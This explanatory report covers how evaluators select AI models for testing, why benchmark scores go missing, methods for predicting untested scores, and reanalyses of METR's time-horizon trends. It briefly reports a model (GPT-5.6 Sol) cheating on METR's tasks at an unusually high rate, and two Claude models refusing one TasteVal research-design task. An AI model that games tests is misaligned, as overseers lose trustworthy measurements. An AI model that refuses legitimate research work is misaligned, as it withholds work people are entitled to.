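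Comparing DeepSeek with GPT-5 shows how far it was from the frontier, while comparing it with GPT-5-mini is more useful for judging value for money. Like the DeepSeek models, gpt-oss has open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained model and run it, so it is a relevant comparison for someone who needs a downloadable model. Using only GPT-5 or only gpt-oss would not help much with both questions. Opus 4 was no longer Anthropic's newest model, since Opus 4.1 had come out in August.

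Open weights also let a government institute test a foreign model without asking its developer for access. A closed Chinese model would be harder to include, even if it were stronger. A comparison limited to China and the United States leaves out developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France.

### What each criterion leaves out

Evaluators who choose models by expected risk spend their limited staff time on the models that could do the most harm. But they have to estimate the risk before testing, usually from the developer's claims, earlier models or public scores, so a model that everyone expects to be harmless may go untested. They also learn little about small, cheap models, which can matter because many more people can afford to run them.

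Choosing the newest or strongest models works for charting the frontier, but it leaves out older models that customers still use, unless the evaluator goes back and runs them on new tests. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) choose tasks by similar reasoning. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design and quantitative trading. They exclude government and real estate, and argue that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. Their results are therefore most informative about work where an expensive model might pay for itself.

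The number of users is a reasonable guide to how many people a model's abilities could affect. ARC Prize's revenue threshold is only loosely related to the number of users, because it measures the revenue of a service rather than of a model. It can include a little-used model from a large company and exclude a strong one from a new company. A free model may have millions of users and no revenue, and an internal model has no customers.

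A price limit makes an evaluator's budget predictable, but it excludes the most expensive ways of using a model, which may include the ones that perform best. Scaffolds differ so much in cost that the same model might fit under ARC Prize's cap with one scaffold and exceed it with another.

Private tasks further restrict which models evaluators can test, because both METR and ARC Prize need the hosting company to keep no record of the tasks. For a closed model, the evaluator often needs an agreement with the developer. If the developer refuses, the evaluator must either skip the model or risk exposing its tasks. If the model has open weights, the evaluator can look for another host, as ARC Prize does when the developer doesn't offer its own service.

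### Published results for recent models

The next table lists results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi K2 Thinking is the newest open-weight model in METR's log, but it is more than a year old and may not be the strongest open model available now. Evaluators not listed beside a model may still have tested it.

| Model | Evaluator | Result | Effort setting, if known | Publication |
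|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | METR | Assessment of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model | | November 9, 2026 (release day) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Artificial Analysis | Intelligence Index | Maximum | By November 11 (within 2 days) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Epoch AI | Capabilities Index | | November 11 (2 days) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Epoch AI | Real work tasks | | November 17 (8 days) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Artificial Analysis | Factual test | Maximum | November 2026 |
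| GPT-6.2 Astra | Epoch AI | Capabilities Index and real work tasks | | November 17, 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Artificial Analysis | Factual test | | October 2026 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | METR | Time horizon | | November 19, 2025 (13 days) |

METR's entry for Fable 5.2 needs some interpretation because METR (2026) assessed an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. METR's observations date from September 23, 47 days before release, and are good evidence about the underlying model's abilities but weaker evidence about what a Fable customer can get it to do. Whether Fable 5.2 counts as tested by METR depends on which of those the reader wants to know.

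The publication date can also make testing look faster than it was. METR's assessment appeared on release day because most of the work came earlier. Artificial Analysis' result appeared within two days of release, but that doesn't show when its tests began. The wait after release is what matters to a customer choosing a model, but comparing how quickly evaluators work requires both the start and publication dates.

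ARC Prize has published results for GPT-6 Astra under two different scaffolds, but these don't substitute for missing results on its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Google also has a newer model than Argon, Gemini 4 Neon, which Kan and colleagues had tested by November 26. If an evaluator takes two or three months to publish, the developer may already have released a successor.

### Why a blank cell does not reveal its cause

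If a model has no time horizon on METR's chart, METR may never have tested it. But METR may also have started testing it and not finished, produced an estimate it didn't trust, or used other tests.

The reasons differed for two models from June 2026. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. METR (2026) did begin a time-horizon evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how staff treated cheating. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold.

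Neither of those two models nor GPT-5.5 had an entry in the chart's log by September 2. METR's list of gaps gave no individual reason for GPT-5.5's absence, and the chart does not distinguish between the three missing models.

The difference affects how an analyst should fill in the missing values. METR's difficulty with Mythos 5 suggests that the model's time horizon is near or beyond the range METR's tasks can measure. For Sol, the analyst first has to decide whether exploiting a flaw in a test should ever count as success. GPT-5.5's absence gives no clue to its time horizon. Filling all three gaps with the average of the tested models would probably put Mythos 5 too low, and it would give Sol a single number even though METR's result changed with the scoring rule.

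## Statistical experiments: can the score of an untested model be predicted?

An evaluator that can't afford every run can give each model fewer questions or tests and estimate the full result from those. It can also skip a run and predict the missing score from the others in the score matrix. The first method still requires access to the model, so it only helps with gaps caused by cost. Prediction works without access if someone has published a few other scores for the model. Neither method helps outsiders with an internal model that has no published scores.

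Both approaches work because scores are correlated. A model that does well on one test usually does well on others.

### A prediction from three scores

Suppose model A scores 80% on test X and 50% on test Y. Model B scores 90% on X, and nobody has run it on Y. The simplest assumption is that a score depends on the model's ability minus the test's difficulty.

Subtracting percentages doesn't work, because a model with 20% on X would end up with −10% on Y. Statisticians use odds instead. A's 80% on X means four successes for every failure, and its 50% on Y means one success for every failure, so moving from X to Y divides the odds by four. B's odds on X are 9 to 1. Dividing by four gives 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. With logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

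log-odds of B on Y = 2.20 − (1.39 − 0) = 0.81, which is 69%.

Now suppose B's developer trained it on problems much like those in X, and B would otherwise have scored 80% on X, the same as A. If the training doesn't carry over to Y, B will score 50% on Y, and the estimate will be 19 points too high. The three known scores are the same in both cases, so the error can't be detected from them.

Special training of A also distorts the prediction. If it raised A's score on X from 60% to 80%, then Y looks harder relative to X than it is, and the correct estimate for B would have been 86%. The same error affects every other prediction of a model's score on Y that relies on A's scores. More tests taken by both models would help expose the problem, and practical methods use hundreds or thousands of scores.

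### How Epoch AI links models that share few tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a version of this calculation. It comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original form:

expected score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and σ converts log-odds back into a percentage. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α, which was 1 for both tests in the worked example, determines how fast scores rise with capability. Epoch AI gives the example of two tests that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 more on ARC-AGI, which has a slope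 of 0.21.

Two models can be compared even if they have no test in common. Suppose one model took tests 1 and 2, a second took tests 2 and 3, and a third took tests 3 and 4. The second model's results show how hard test 3 is compared with test 2, which puts the other two models on the same scale. In practice, a computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible scores. If a single test links a model to the rest, the model's estimated capability depends heavily on that test's estimated difficulty, and Ho and colleagues left out models with three scores or fewer.

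Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version that gives a range for each model. It requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for guessing, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about exactly how capable a model is. The rule is reasonable, but it could exclude a very strong model that scores above 90% on the older tests and below 10% on the newest ones.

Ho and colleagues found that curves fitted using a single number per model explain, on average, 81% of the variation in scores for tests with more than 40 scores, and 71% for tests with more than 25. These figures measure fit to the same scores used to create the curves, so they probably overstate how well the method would predict missing scores.

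The prediction errors also follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its fitted score predicted on the software problems of SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that developers optimize for different skills, a milder form of the special-training problem.

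One response is to measure capability with more scores. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four, covering fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. But the extra detail makes the fit less stable. Four of its ten runs settled on a different solution, which shifted the projected dates for surpassing some human groups by months or years.

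### Inferring a time horizon before METR measures it

METR often publishes a model's time horizon long after the model's release, so people have tried to infer time horizons from other tests. Ho and colleagues randomly chose about 60% of the models METR had measured, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of time horizon, and checked it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation. Single tests mostly did worse, with a median of 62% across the 18 tests that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons less accurately than guessing the average would have.

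The line's formula is

time horizon = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58).

The predicted time horizon grows exponentially with capability, *C*, so overestimating *C* by 0.1 raises the prediction by about 45%. The ten best models in the data had *C* values within roughly 0.2 of each other, a factor of two in time horizon. The predictions are accurate enough to tell whether a model can do tasks lasting hours rather than minutes, but not to rank the best models.

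Such estimates can be fragile, as a February 2026 post on a public forum shows. Its author wanted time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex before METR had published any. Epoch AI's data had too few scores for the two models, so the author added four newer tests, refitted the index, and fitted a line to eight recent models that METR had measured. Only one of the tests, Terminal-Bench 2.0, had scores for both new models, with Codex at 65% and Opus at 63%.

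The first fit nevertheless put Opus far ahead, mainly because of its very high score on ARC-AGI-2, which the fit treated as the hardest test. The author suspected that both developers had published the tests on which their models did best, so didn't believe the result and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex instead.

Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. Adding them lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro. Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead at about 11 hours. As in the worked example, a third model's results had changed the order of two others by changing the estimated difficulty of the tests. The author didn't fully trust the Gemini figure either, because METR's result for the previous Gemini had been 18.5% below the fitted value.

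### BenchPress: filling in the whole matrix

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested how many factors, or numbers per model, best predict a model's missing scores. They hid known scores in their matrix of 84 models and 133 tests and tried to recover them with one factor, two factors and so on. The error was lowest with two, which is what they mean by calling the matrix "effectively rank-2". The main factor is general capability, and all 133 tests depend on it in the same direction. The second factor separates long-context and coding tests from agentic search and competition mathematics, and doesn't order models by strength.

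They also looked at blocks of the matrix with no empty cells, and two factors explained more than 90% of the variation in each. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. One of the blocks has 13 tests but only six models. Once the averages are removed, six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so two factors would explain much of the variation in almost any data.

Their predictor, BenchPress, converts percentages to log-odds and puts all tests on a common scale. It then predicts each cell as

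overall average + model's offset + test's offset + two-factor correction,

and converts the result back. The offsets do the same job as ability and difficulty in the worked example. The correction allows for a model that is unusually good at one type of test, provided that enough other models have the same tendency for BenchPress to learn it. If a developer trains a model for one particular test, no such pattern exists.

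Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest of the data, with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. They note that repeating a test can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and that running it with different software can change it by more than 5. A typical prediction is therefore about as far off as another evaluator's rerun might be. Some errors are much larger than the median, however, and the average accuracy of the predictions varied about 40-fold between models.

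Predicted scores put two models in the right order 83.8% of the time, and 92.1% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart. That may be accurate enough for a rough ranking, but the leading models are often less than five points apart.

GPT-5.5 was also tested as a predictor. Given the scores of five similar models, it had a median error of 3.5 points, lower than that of BenchPress. When the names of the models and tests were hidden, its error rose to 4.7 points. Some of its advantage must have come from recognizing the names, and it may have memorized some of the scores.

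#### Five tests instead of 133

If most scores are predictable, an evaluator could run a few tests on each new model and predict its other scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the best few tests by adding one at a time, always choosing the one that most reduced the prediction error. The best five were GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, with a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set of GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot (coding), MATH-500 and AIME 2026 (both mathematics) had a median error of 4.55 points.

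Both figures are optimistic because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five tests using the same matrix on which they measured the error, and because they counted the scores of those tests as predictions with zero error. They say that anyone with a different matrix should repeat the search for tests.

#### The test on 27 new models

A stricter experiment covered 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, each with more than 20 known scores. BenchPress predicted each model's scores using only the scores of models released earlier and one, five or ten of the new model's own. The median error fell from 9.20 points with one score to 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

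Much of that improvement arises because the calculation again counted the revealed scores as zero errors. If a model has 30 known scores and ten are revealed, ten of its 30 errors are automatically zero, so the median of all 30 is only about the 25th percentile of the 20 real errors. The 2.57 figure is therefore lower than the typical prediction error. The figure for a single revealed score, 9.20, is barely affected, and it is the most relevant one for a model about which outsiders know very little.

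The 27 models also stop at GPT-5.1, from November 2025, although the matrix runs to May 2026. Zeng and Papailiopoulos set this limit before looking at any errors, arguing that predictions for the latest models would have used almost the full matrix and so wouldn't test prediction from old data. Their reason is fair, but it leaves the experiment without results for the 2026 models.

#### Which predictions to trust

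Predictions were better for models with many known scores, for models similar to others in the matrix, and when the matrix included recent releases. Tests were easier to predict if many models had taken them and scores on another test closely tracked theirs. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used signals like these, plus the amount of disagreement between prediction methods, to estimate how risky each prediction is. The median error was only 1.83 points in the fifth of cells rated safest. An evaluator could skip those runs and spend its money on the cells with the riskiest predictions.

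None of these experiments can detect the bias from scores that are missing not at random, because they can only check predictions against published scores. If developers tend to withhold low scores, BenchPress will overestimate the missing ones. For a dangerous ability the bias could go the other way, since a developer may be reluctant to publish a high score.

### Choosing tests that predict other tests

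*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) studied how to choose tests, using 11 score matrices, and found that the number of factors needed to explain 90% of the variation differed widely. Two were enough for 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a general knowledge test, but a matrix of 118 models and 114 more varied tests needed eight. AI ability therefore can't be assumed to have two dimensions. In a smaller version of the BenchPress matrix, Smola found that too few models had scores on the same tests to estimate the correlations well. Two factors may predict best on BenchPress partly because there is too little data to estimate more.

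The method Smola recommends is called facility location, after the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. It chooses a set of tests *S* to maximize

the sum, over every test *j*, of the highest correlation between *j* and any test in *S*,

with negative correlations counted as zero. Imagine three nearly identical chemistry tests and a test that correlates with nothing. Facility location takes one chemistry test, which stands in for the other two. A rival approach looks for the greatest uncertainty and soon takes the isolated test, because the others predict it worst. But running it helps to predict nothing else. Adding tests one at a time is also guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible total, so there is no need to search every combination.

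To check the selections, Smola estimated the correlations on some models and used them to predict the scores of others. Facility location was never significantly worse than the two information-based methods or three simpler ones, and it was significantly better in about half to two-thirds of the comparisons. It was also the best method or close to it when the held-out models were released later, and when tests had different costs.

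The result for later models is a comparison between ways of choosing tests, so facility location can remain the best method even if every method predicts new models less accurately than old ones. A test can also be essential for judging risk for the same reason that it is a poor choice for predicting others. If a test of some biological skill correlates with nothing else, facility location will tend to leave it out, but the evaluator has to run it because the remaining tests can't predict its score.

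### Fewer questions per test

The largest savings came from older tests made up of short questions. On Stanford's HELM, the saving was 100- to 200-fold, according to Hugging Face. The 2023 research that found this also produced Flash-HELM, which tests every model cheaply and reserves thorough runs for the best ones. Anchor Points ranked 87 combinations of model and prompt using 1 to 30 examples. In 2024, tinyBenchmarks cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

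Agent tests don't shrink nearly as much. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) studied eight of them, with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, and proposed running only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. These tasks are the most informative because a task solved by a share *p* of agents provides information in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is one half, and zero when every agent or no agent solves the task, since the result then can't be used to distinguish between them.

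This removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks in the seven tests where it worked. Hugging Face puts the saving at a factor of 2 to 3.5, and Ndzomga's own percentages work out at 1.8 to 3.3. There are several reasons why it isn't larger:

- Agent tests are already short. The eight have between 45 and 307 tasks, compared with thousands of questions in MMLU.
- The tasks have little in common. The average correlation between two tasks was between 0.03 and 0.30, so one task is a poor substitute for another.
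- Each result is noisy. An agent takes many steps, and most of the data contain only one attempt per task.
- The scaffold matters as well as the model, so a shortened test has to work for scaffolds that nobody has tried yet.

Some tests train a new model as part of each attempt, and for those Hugging Face knows of no general way to save anything.

The shortened tests are much better at ranking agents than at estimating their scores. Ndzomga selected tasks using some scaffolds and predicted results for another. With the best selection method for each test, about 90% of pairs of agents were ranked in the right order, but the predictions explained only 65% of the variation in scores. On the web-browsing test Online Mind2Web, the score predictions were worse than guessing the average, even though the ranking was good. Ndzomga therefore advises against using shortened tests for claims about absolute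 capability.

Dropping the hardest tasks is a particular problem for claims about what no model can do, because a much stronger model would first stand out on those tasks. They add mostly noise to rankings of existing agents, since almost all of those agents fail them. Ndzomga recommends a full run after a large jump in capability, and found that the method needs five to ten full runs before it becomes reliable.

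### A guarantee for the score, given access

Most of these methods produce an estimate without a dependable margin of error. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, provide one with a method called Factorized Active Querying. It uses earlier models' answers to predict how a new model will do on every question in a large bank. Then it picks questions at random, favoring the informative ones, and corrects the prediction after each answer. A single question gives the estimate

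average predicted score + (actual result − predicted result) / (*N* × *q*),

where *N* is the number of questions in the bank and *q* is the probability of picking that one. The final estimate is the average over all questions asked.

The correction keeps bad predictions from biasing the estimate, although they still widen its margin of error. Suppose the method uses past models to predict that a new model will score 60%, but the model would really score 75%. If the method picks all questions with equal probability and doesn't update its predictions, the corrections will average +15 points, so the estimate will average 75%.

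In experiments with over 4,400 models and 21,500 questions, the method needed up to five times fewer questions than picking them uniformly for the same margin of error. It still needed fewer when Wu and colleagues deleted various amounts of the historical data. But they deleted the data at random, and real gaps aren't random, so the reduction might be smaller in practice. The guarantee doesn't depend on the historical data.

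The method depends on asking many questions, because its margin of error is only approximately right for a finite number. Wu and colleagues also calculated a simple bound that would hold exactly. With 1,200 questions it came to plus or minus 157 percentage points, which is useless, though they think better bounds may be possible. Most agent tests have far fewer than 1,200 tasks. The method also needs the new model's answers, so it can make testing cheaper but can't help when evaluators lack access to the model.

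### Models stronger than any before them

The main objection to predicting scores is that it works worst for the models that matter most for risk. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested this with 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Each method estimated a new model's full score from that model's answers to 50 questions and other models' complete results.

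The experiments used two setups. In one, the methods learned from complete results for a random three-quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In the other, they learned from the weakest half of the models and predicted the scores of the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
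|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random questions with a regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, with a regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Main tinyBenchmarks method | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Prediction with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression had the lowest error when predicting models similar to those it was fitted on, but for stronger models its error was almost three times that of a plain average. Asking more questions barely helped, because the regression was fitted to the relationship between weak models' answers and their full scores, which did not hold for stronger models. The plain average uses no data from other models, so it was as accurate for strong models as for weak ones.

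Only the method with a correction, which works on a similar principle to Factorized Active Querying, beat the plain average for stronger models. Its advantage was small, at 12.6% with 50 questions and 2.3% with 200. An evaluator with access to a record-setting model gains very little from past results and would do better to ask the model more questions.

The experiment is a harder test than most real releases because it leaves a gap between the weakest half and the strongest 30%, whereas a new model is often only slightly better than the last one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that high-scoring models were easier to predict than low-scoring ones, but in that comparison BenchPress had half of each model's own scores and could use scores from other strong models. Their 27 new models were newer than the training data but not necessarily better than everything in it, so that experiment doesn't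 settle the question either. Zeng and Papailiopoulos agree that BenchPress is unreliable for a model unlike any in the matrix.

The index formula shows why the difficulty is hard to avoid. Suppose the best existing model scores 2% on a hacking test, and a new model is two units more capable on the log-odds scale. The new model should score 5% if the test's slope is 0.5, 13% if it is 1, and 53% if it is 2. Slopes do differ this much between tests, as WeirdML and ARC-AGI show, but when every earlier model has scored close to zero, the data contain almost no information about the slope.

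The resulting errors may also tend to be falsely reassuring. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests because few models have done well on them. If so, it will predict too low a score for the first model to make real progress on such a test.

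## Reanalyses of published results: what changes when a model is left out

An analyst who can't predict a model's missing score can still work out how much it would affect the conclusion. The usual check is to remove one model from a set that all have scores and see whether the conclusion changes. Some conclusions still hold when almost every model is removed, while others fail when one is missing.

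### Successes, ceilings and gaps

One success is enough to show that AI can do something. If a model breaks into a practice network without help or a leaked solution, the capability exists, regardless of which other models the evaluator skipped.

The claim that no model can do something is much easier to disprove, because it requires every model to fail in every configuration. Even if 99 out of 100 models are tested, the claim may be wrong if the missing model is the strongest. Leaving out a setting can also make it wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, passed 50% on Claw-Eval only at high effort, so testing it only up to medium effort would have underestimated its best performance.

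METR's latest results include a ceiling of this kind. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues report results only for public models. A single useful evaluation from an internal model would disprove the broader claim that AI can't design useful ones.

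Some analyses leave out a whole developer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Extrapolating from Epoch AI's index gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for September 1, 2026. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's estimate from its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic hasn't published figures in the same detail, and lists "Perhaps Anthropic is Just Far Ahead" among the objections.

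Leaving out Anthropic's models doesn't affect the comparison between OpenAI and Google, but it leaves a serious gap in the evidence for any claim about the limits of AI in general, since Anthropic makes some of the strongest models.

The gap between two groups' best models depends only on the top score in each group. Suppose three models from one country score 60, 71 and 74 on a test, and three from another score 55, 58 and 68. The gap is 6 points. If only five of the six models had been tested, the gap would still be 6 points if the missing model were the one that scored 60, but 16 if it were the one that scored 68.

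### A trend worked by hand

Trends are harder to reason about, because every model has some influence on the line. Take five invented models, released four months apart, with time horizons of 1, 2, 3, 8 and 20 hours. Steady doubling makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the analyst converts the horizons to base-2 logarithms (0, 1, 1.58, 3 and 4.32) and fits a line by least squares. With *x* for the month and *y* for the logarithm,

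slope = *Sxy* / *Sxx* = 42.6 / 160 = 0.266 doublings a month.

*Sxx* is the sum of (*x* − mean)² over the five models, and *Sxy* is the sum of (*x* − mean) × *y*. The horizon therefore doubles every 3.8 months. The line forecasts a horizon of 75.5 hours at month 24, which is 6.24 doublings from one hour. The results below repeat the calculation with each model left out in turn.

| Model left out | Doubling time | Forecast for month 24 |
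|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 months | 75.5 hours |
| Month 0 (1 hour) | 3.5 months | 88.0 hours |
| Month 4 (2 hours) | 3.7 months | 76.8 hours |
| Month 8 (3 hours) | 3.8 months | 80.9 hours |
| Month 12 (8 hours) | 3.7 months | 77.6 hours |
| Month 16 (20 hours) | 4.2 months | 52.3 hours |

Losing the newest model cuts the forecast by almost a third. Losing the middle one doesn't change the doubling time at all.

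Statisticians measure a point's pull on the line by its leverage,

1/*n* + (*x* − mean)² / *Sxx*,

where *n* is the number of models. The leverages here are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. A leverage of 0.6 means that if a model's logarithm went up by one, the line at that month would go up by 0.6. This can hide how surprising a new model is. The 20-hour model lies only 16% above the full line, but the line through the other four predicts 13.9 hours for month 16, which the model beat by 44%. It had pulled the line most of the way toward itself.

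By this measure the oldest model has as much leverage as the newest. What sets the newest apart is its effect on a forecast. Each model's weight in the forecast for month 24 is

1/*n* + (*x* − mean) × (24 − mean) / *Sxx*,

which gives −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 from oldest to newest. If the newest horizon is 10% too high, the forecast is also 10% too high. A 10% overestimate of the oldest lowers the forecast by about 6%, because it makes growth look slower.

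These effects shrink as more models are included. METR had 11 record-setting models on its enlarged task set in January 2026. If 11 models were evenly spaced, the newest would have a leverage of 0.32.

### Where the trend starts

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update, re-estimated 14 of 33 models. METR skipped some models because they were no longer available or had never been near the frontier, and it skipped GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed major changes to the scaffold. As a result, the new task set had no results for models from before 2023, the early part of the trend.

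METR combined old-task horizons for the early models with new-task horizons for the rest, to preserve the long trend. It also fitted shorter trends.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (hybrid) |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The match in the top row is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because both fits use the same horizons for the earliest models. Those models have high leverage because their dates are far from the average. The hybrid can't show whether the new tasks would have changed their horizons.

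In the last column, dropping the older models shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 89, which raises the growth in a year from 3.6-fold to 17-fold. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. A year later, the horizon would be about 19 hours on the long trend and about 93 hours on the trend from 2024. Leaving out a single model in the worked example made a much smaller difference.

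The right start date depends on whether the pace of progress really changed. If it did, a forecast should leave out the older models because they reflect the earlier pace. Otherwise, leaving them out discards useful data and makes the trend depend on a few recent results. METR gives no confidence interval for either trend from 2024, and with so few models it would probably be wide.

A doubling time is easy to misread when it is quoted without its start date. Newsroom America reports that METR's original chart showed a doubling time of four months, but METR found about seven months in March 2025. Four months is closer to the figure on METR's new tasks for models released since 2023.

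### Separating new tasks from a new set of models

The drop from 165 days to 131 in the middle row may have come from METR changing its tasks, from it having fewer models, or from both. To separate these causes, an analyst has to hold one fixed. The models can be held fixed for the seven that METR lists with both old and new horizons.

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
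| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Fitting a line to these seven models by release date gives a doubling time of 174 days with the old horizons and 138 days with the new ones. This 21% fall matches the one in METR's own trends, even though both fits here use the same models. The smaller set of models therefore explains little or none of the change.

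Most of the apparent speed-up across the seven models came from lower estimates for two versions of GPT-4 from 2023. Updating only those two estimates shortens the doubling time from 174 days to 146, which is more than three-quarters of the whole change. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and calls the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

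METR changed its testing software at the same time, which could also have affected the results. It ran three models on the new tasks with both the old software and the new. The results were 56 and 57 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 116 and 119 for o3, and 6 and 5 for GPT-4o, so the software probably had little effect on the trend.

Missing tasks can create the same confusion as missing models. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design and interpret AI experiments. It scored them by comparing the computing time they needed to reach a result with the time human experts needed to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data, then rescored every model and the experts on the other seven tasks. Opus 5.5's score went from 2.30 times the experts' efficiency to 2.25, so the missing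 task had made little difference.

Their trend is more sensitive to the choice of measure. Efficiency at the frontier has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before. When the same models are measured only by the quality of the final result, there is no acceleration, and the doubling time is 14.6 months for the whole period from 2023.

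### When the newest model is also the least certain

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Opus 4.5 then had the longest, at about five hours. Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the trend from 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. Recent growth might have been faster than that trend, so Cotra's median guess was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40.

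Then METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. Because of this one model, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative by March 5, less than two months after it was made.

The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is the same as METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5, so the interval alone doesn't rule out that the two models were equally capable. A direct comparison would be more precise because both models attempted the same tasks, but hardly any of those tasks were long enough to show where a model this strong starts to fail.

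METR later tried leaving out tasks instead of models. When it removed the public tasks, about 15% of the set, the time horizon of most models changed by no more than 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done so well on RE-Bench's machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

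Even easy tasks affect a model's estimated time horizon. Opus 4.6 failed some tasks shorter than 15 minutes, and when METR counted them all as successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those occasional failures, the fitted curve can drop more steeply and so reaches 50% success at a shorter task length. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its curve lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

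This is awkward for forecasting, because the newest model usually has the largest weight and the least reliable score. In the worked example, cutting the last horizon by 40% would lower the forecast for month 24 from 75.5 hours to about 45, a larger change than leaving the model out.

### Reanalyses that keep every model

METR changed its tasks again in the November 2026 update, adding much longer and more open-ended ones, Newsroom America reports. If a trend fitted to the new results has a different doubling time from the 89 or 131 days in *Time Horizon 1.1*, that alone won't show that progress has slowed or sped up. To check, one would again have to compare the same models on both sets of tasks.

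Other reanalyses have kept METR's models and changed the statistics. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varies the human time for each task, which METR treats as exactly known. Some tasks have only a few human attempts, and others have no successful ones. When ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through to the results, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

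There is a simple reason why the two behave so differently. If every horizon is too high by the same factor *c*, then

log(*c* × horizon) = log(*c*) + log(horizon),

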